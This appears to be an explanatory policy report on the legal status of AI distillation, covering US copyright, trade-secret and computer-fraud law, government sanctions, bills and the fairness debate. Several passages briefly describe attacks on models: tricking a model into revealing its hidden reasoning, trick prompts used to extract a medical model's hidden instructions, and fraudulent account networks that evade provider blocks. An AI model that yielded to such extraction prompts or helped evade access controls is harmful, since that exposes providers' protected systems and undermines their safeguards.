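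### Who owns a model's answer

American copyright law protects only works with a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register a picture whose only listed author was a machine. The Office has also said that writing a prompt usually doesn't give the user enough control to count as the author. An ordinary answer from Claude or GPT therefore probably has no copyright owner in the United States.

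Courts elsewhere have been more willing to recognise copyright in AI output, but have not awarded it to model developers. In 2023, the Beijing Internet Court held that the copyright in an AI-generated picture belonged to the user, who had adjusted the prompts and settings to get it.

The providers' terms also assign to customers whatever rights the providers have in the output. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an annotated copy from August 2026, quotes OpenAI as assigning all its rights, "if any". Anthropic does the same for customers who comply with its terms. A copier who breaks those terms may not receive the rights, but this makes no difference if Anthropic had none.

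The lack of copyright in a model's outputs could weaken the contract. In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California rejected claims that a company had broken X's terms by copying public posts. X didn't own the posts, and the judge thought X was using its terms to create a private copyright system that conflicted with the federal one. *ProCD* supports enforcing the contract, and a provider has a better case than X because its customers pay for access to something that isn't public.

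### Trade secrets and reverse engineering

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, information can be a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A model's weights easily meet this test, but distillation doesn't reveal them. A model's outputs are harder to call secret, since the provider sends them to anyone who pays. Anthropic's terms class outputs as the customer's confidential information.

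The Act also permits reverse engineering, such as buying a rival's engine and taking it apart to learn how it works. A copier could argue that training on purchased answers is similar. That argument is weaker if the copier lied to get access, because the Act lists misrepresentation among the improper ways to acquire a secret.

The number of requests can matter too. In *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a rival used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes from a website where anyone could look up a single quote. An appeals court ruled that taking so many could still amount to stealing the secret database behind them. A provider could make a similar argument about Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude, although a database of prices is easier to identify as a secret than a model's skill at programming.

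Hidden reasoning is the best candidate for trade secret protection. Providers encrypt it and show customers only a summary, so someone who tricks a model into revealing the full trace has obtained something the provider was clearly trying to keep secret. But Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls it a novel question whether systematically extracted outputs are trade secrets at all.

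### Fraudulent accounts

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it illegal to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who looked up a licence plate for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database. By the same reasoning, a customer with a genuine account who trains a competing model has probably broken a contract but not this law.

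The case is stronger against a company that the provider has already shut out. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court found that Power had broken the Act by continuing to collect data after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. Companies that replace banned accounts with new ones under false names are doing something similar. Just Security suggests that this law may fit the campaigns better than trade-secret law, but expects prosecutors to have trouble enforcing charges against people in China.

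LinkedIn's dispute with the data company hiQ suggests that contract claims can succeed where computer-misuse claims are doubtful. An appeals court thought that copying public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But in 2022, a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by copying data and by having contractors use false identities. The companies settled with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ.

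No American court appears to have decided whether a company may train a competing language model on answers from another company's API. Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit against DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax when it accused them of copying its models in February 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*). In a related case, the medical AI company OpenEvidence sued its rival Pathway Medical in 2025, alleging that Pathway had used a doctor's credentials and trick prompts to extract the hidden instructions of OpenEvidence's model. The complaint was about those instructions, not training data.

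Providers may have good reasons not to sue. A defendant could demand details of how the provider detects copying and what it trained its own models on, and a foreign defendant might ignore an American judgment.

### The government's response

By April 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other companies were sharing some information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, they limited what they shared because they were unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to tell one another. Descriptions of fraudulent accounts are most useful within hours, before the copier moves to another provider, so even a short legal review can make them useless. The Law Reform Institute, where the article's author works, asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for guidance like a 2014 statement that reassured companies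 about sharing cybersecurity information.

In a memo published on 23 April, the White House promised to share intelligence with American AI companies, help them develop defences and explore ways to hold foreign copiers accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* describes a later presidential memo directing defence and intelligence officials to work with willing companies on protecting their models.

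In July, the administration moved from general warnings to threats. Hamit (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said the government would consider imposing sanctions on foreign companies whose conduct amounted to intellectual-property theft and adding them to the Entity List. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. The following day, Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable.

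That month, Commerce Department officials also privately warned Chinese regulators in Chengdu that collecting American models' outputs could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft, according to NDTV's copy of the Reuters report. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in AI development. They said they were open to acting in cases of theft but made no concrete commitments, according to an American official.

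The joint advisory of 8 September was the most detailed public accusation. In it, the NSA, CISA and FBI said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. They also advised American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspected distillation. Altering answers only in suspected cases limits the harm to other customers, but an honest customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers without knowing it.

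National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* translates the next-day reply from China's Ministry of Commerce. Besides calling distillation neutral, the ministry objected to American companies' terms of service, especially their broad geographical restrictions, which it called unfair. It accused the US government of using security agencies to protect private companies' commercial interests. It offered talks with the US government and threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

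### Bills and sanctions

The main bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved unanimously in April. It would give the government 180 days to identify the foreign organisations that extract capabilities from American models and the networks that supply their fraudulent accounts. The government would publish their names, and a committee of officials would vote on adding them to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their property but would not have to. Just Security defends this discretion because it would let the president offer not to freeze property in return for better behaviour.

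Maldonado (2026) supports the bill in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law* but thinks it relies too heavily on terms of service. Companies write these terms for their own purposes and often change them, so a company could in effect decide what leads to federal sanctions. Maldonado would punish only systematic extraction combined with intentional account fraud. She also wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each name on the list. This would be a valuable safeguard, since even the September advisory contains a claim that doesn't fit the release dates of the models it names.

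Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November, when Hansen (2026) urged it to do so in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report recommending imposing costs on illicit extraction. Just Security had said the annual defence bill might include the Act. But the three China measures that congressional leaders had agreed to attach by early December dealt with chips and chip-making equipment, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

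A milder proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for preventing them. A Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced it on 22 October, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

The threatened sanctions have been slow to follow. As of 15 October, the government had not put any company on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. On 23 November, the Commerce Department listed Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. But its stated reason was the risk that Apex would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary* in the Chinese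 state newspaper Global Times. Alibaba denies that Apex has ever diverted chips to such users.

Zhipu's case suggests that putting a company on the Entity List would not by itself stop distillation. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and the American agencies say it went on taking outputs from American models. A listing makes it harder to buy chips legally, but it is unlikely to deter someone who already ignores the rules by opening an API account under a false name.

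Just Security therefore recommends the Entity List only as a first step. If the companies continued, the government would forbid American cloud providers to sell them computing power for training. It would also sanction individual researchers and the operators of proxy services, and finally freeze the companies' assets. These measures would be harder to evade but riskier, because China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which American industry has little capacity to replace.

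Full sanctions would affect American companies too. The House committees found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy, and a company that has built a product on one might not know whether it could legally keep using the model. Courts may also limit what the government does. In October, a federal judge blocked some of the restrictions that followed when the Pentagon listed Alibaba as a company that supports the Chinese military, according to Global Times.

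### Distillation and chip controls

Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for stricter export controls on chips. It says that much of Chinese companies' rapid progress came from American models, and that people who wrongly credit this progress to innovation conclude that the controls have failed. It adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips, so limiting chips also limits distillation.

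If Anthropic is right about the first point, Chinese companies would be further behind without the outputs of American models, and the controls have worked better than benchmark scores suggest. But API access also lets those companies get around the controls, so stricter controls would make distillation more attractive.

The second point applies mainly to the later stages. Collecting answers takes hardly any of the copier's own computing power, and fine-tuning the s1 student model took very little. Training a model with trillions of parameters takes far more, as does the reinforcement learning that usually follows. A shortage of chips would therefore limit what a company could do with the answers more than how many it could collect.

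The argument also depends on how much the data helped. Nathan Lambert thinks it was useful but not crucial, and people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. If they are right, distillation doesn't account for most of those developers' progress, and supporters of chip controls need other evidence that the policy works. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Washington think tank IAPS, nevertheless recommends that the White House address distillation and chip access together.

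In Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution treats defences against distillation and limits on overseas computing as separate constraints. He expects better defences to slow the smaller updates that companies make by training an existing model further, and limits on overseas computing to delay new flagship models, which need a large pretraining run.

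Testing this prediction could help show which policy matters more, but the measures came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. Anthropic announced its stronger defences in October, OpenAI followed in November, and an American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres took effect on 19 November. A week later, Reuters reported that Zhipu's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, expected in November, was behind schedule. One source said that the new restrictions could delay it until 2027.

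### The fairness objection

Many people found Anthropic's complaint hypocritical. American companies trained their models on text from the internet without asking most of the people who wrote it, and sometimes against the rules of the websites they copied. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, to settle a lawsuit over its downloads from pirate libraries. Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI company, said Anthropic was "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale", according to Just Security.

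The companies argue that training on copyrighted text without permission can be fair use, and the same argument could also protect those who train on their models' outputs. In June 2025 a federal judge accepted the argument for books Anthropic had bought, but not for its pirated library. A model's answers probably have no copyright, so there seems to be little reason to give them more protection than a novel. The best counterexample is *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*, in which a court in Delaware rejected a fair-use defence in 2025. Ross had trained its search tool on a competitor's legal summaries, which is close to distillation, but human editors had written those summaries.

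Just Security replies that the Chinese companies used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts to get past restrictions, that authors can sue American companies in American courts, and that the government has its own interest in keeping these capabilities from China's military. The fraud is a real difference, but the objection is much harder to answer if the offence is just breaking a website's terms, because the American companies may have done that too. This is another reason to prefer Maldonado's narrower definition.

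American companies also train on Chinese models' outputs. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Cases like this are what the Chinese ministry means by a double standard, and they support its claim that distillation is normal practice. However, Moonshot publishes K2.5's weights for others to use, so nobody needed a false account to get its outputs.

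### Academic and open research

The restrictions aimed at Chinese companies also affect researchers. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups because distillers often used these routes to set up fraudulent accounts. Students and small laboratories are the least able to negotiate special access.

A university that trains an open model on a closed model's answers also takes a legal risk, because it may not know whether the provider regards the new model as a competitor. Stanford limited Alpaca to academic research because of this risk. People who later use public datasets of such answers face uncertainty too, since they may not know which model wrote a given answer or what its provider's terms allowed.

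Research on defences needs protection as well. Carlini and colleagues had OpenAI's permission when they extracted parts of its models, but researchers can't test a provider's defences independently if the provider decides who may try. Maldonado wants the law to explicitly exempt academic research, open-source development and legitimate security testing. The theft bill covers only closed models and foreign organisations, so its direct effect on American universities would probably be small, but Maldonado worries that political pressure could later extend it.

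Open developers can avoid most of these problems by using open-weight teacher models, as OpenThoughts did with Alibaba's QwQ-32B. But many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and full sanctions on their developers could make those models legally risky to use. American open researchers could then lose access to many of the best open-weight teachers as well as the proprietary ones.
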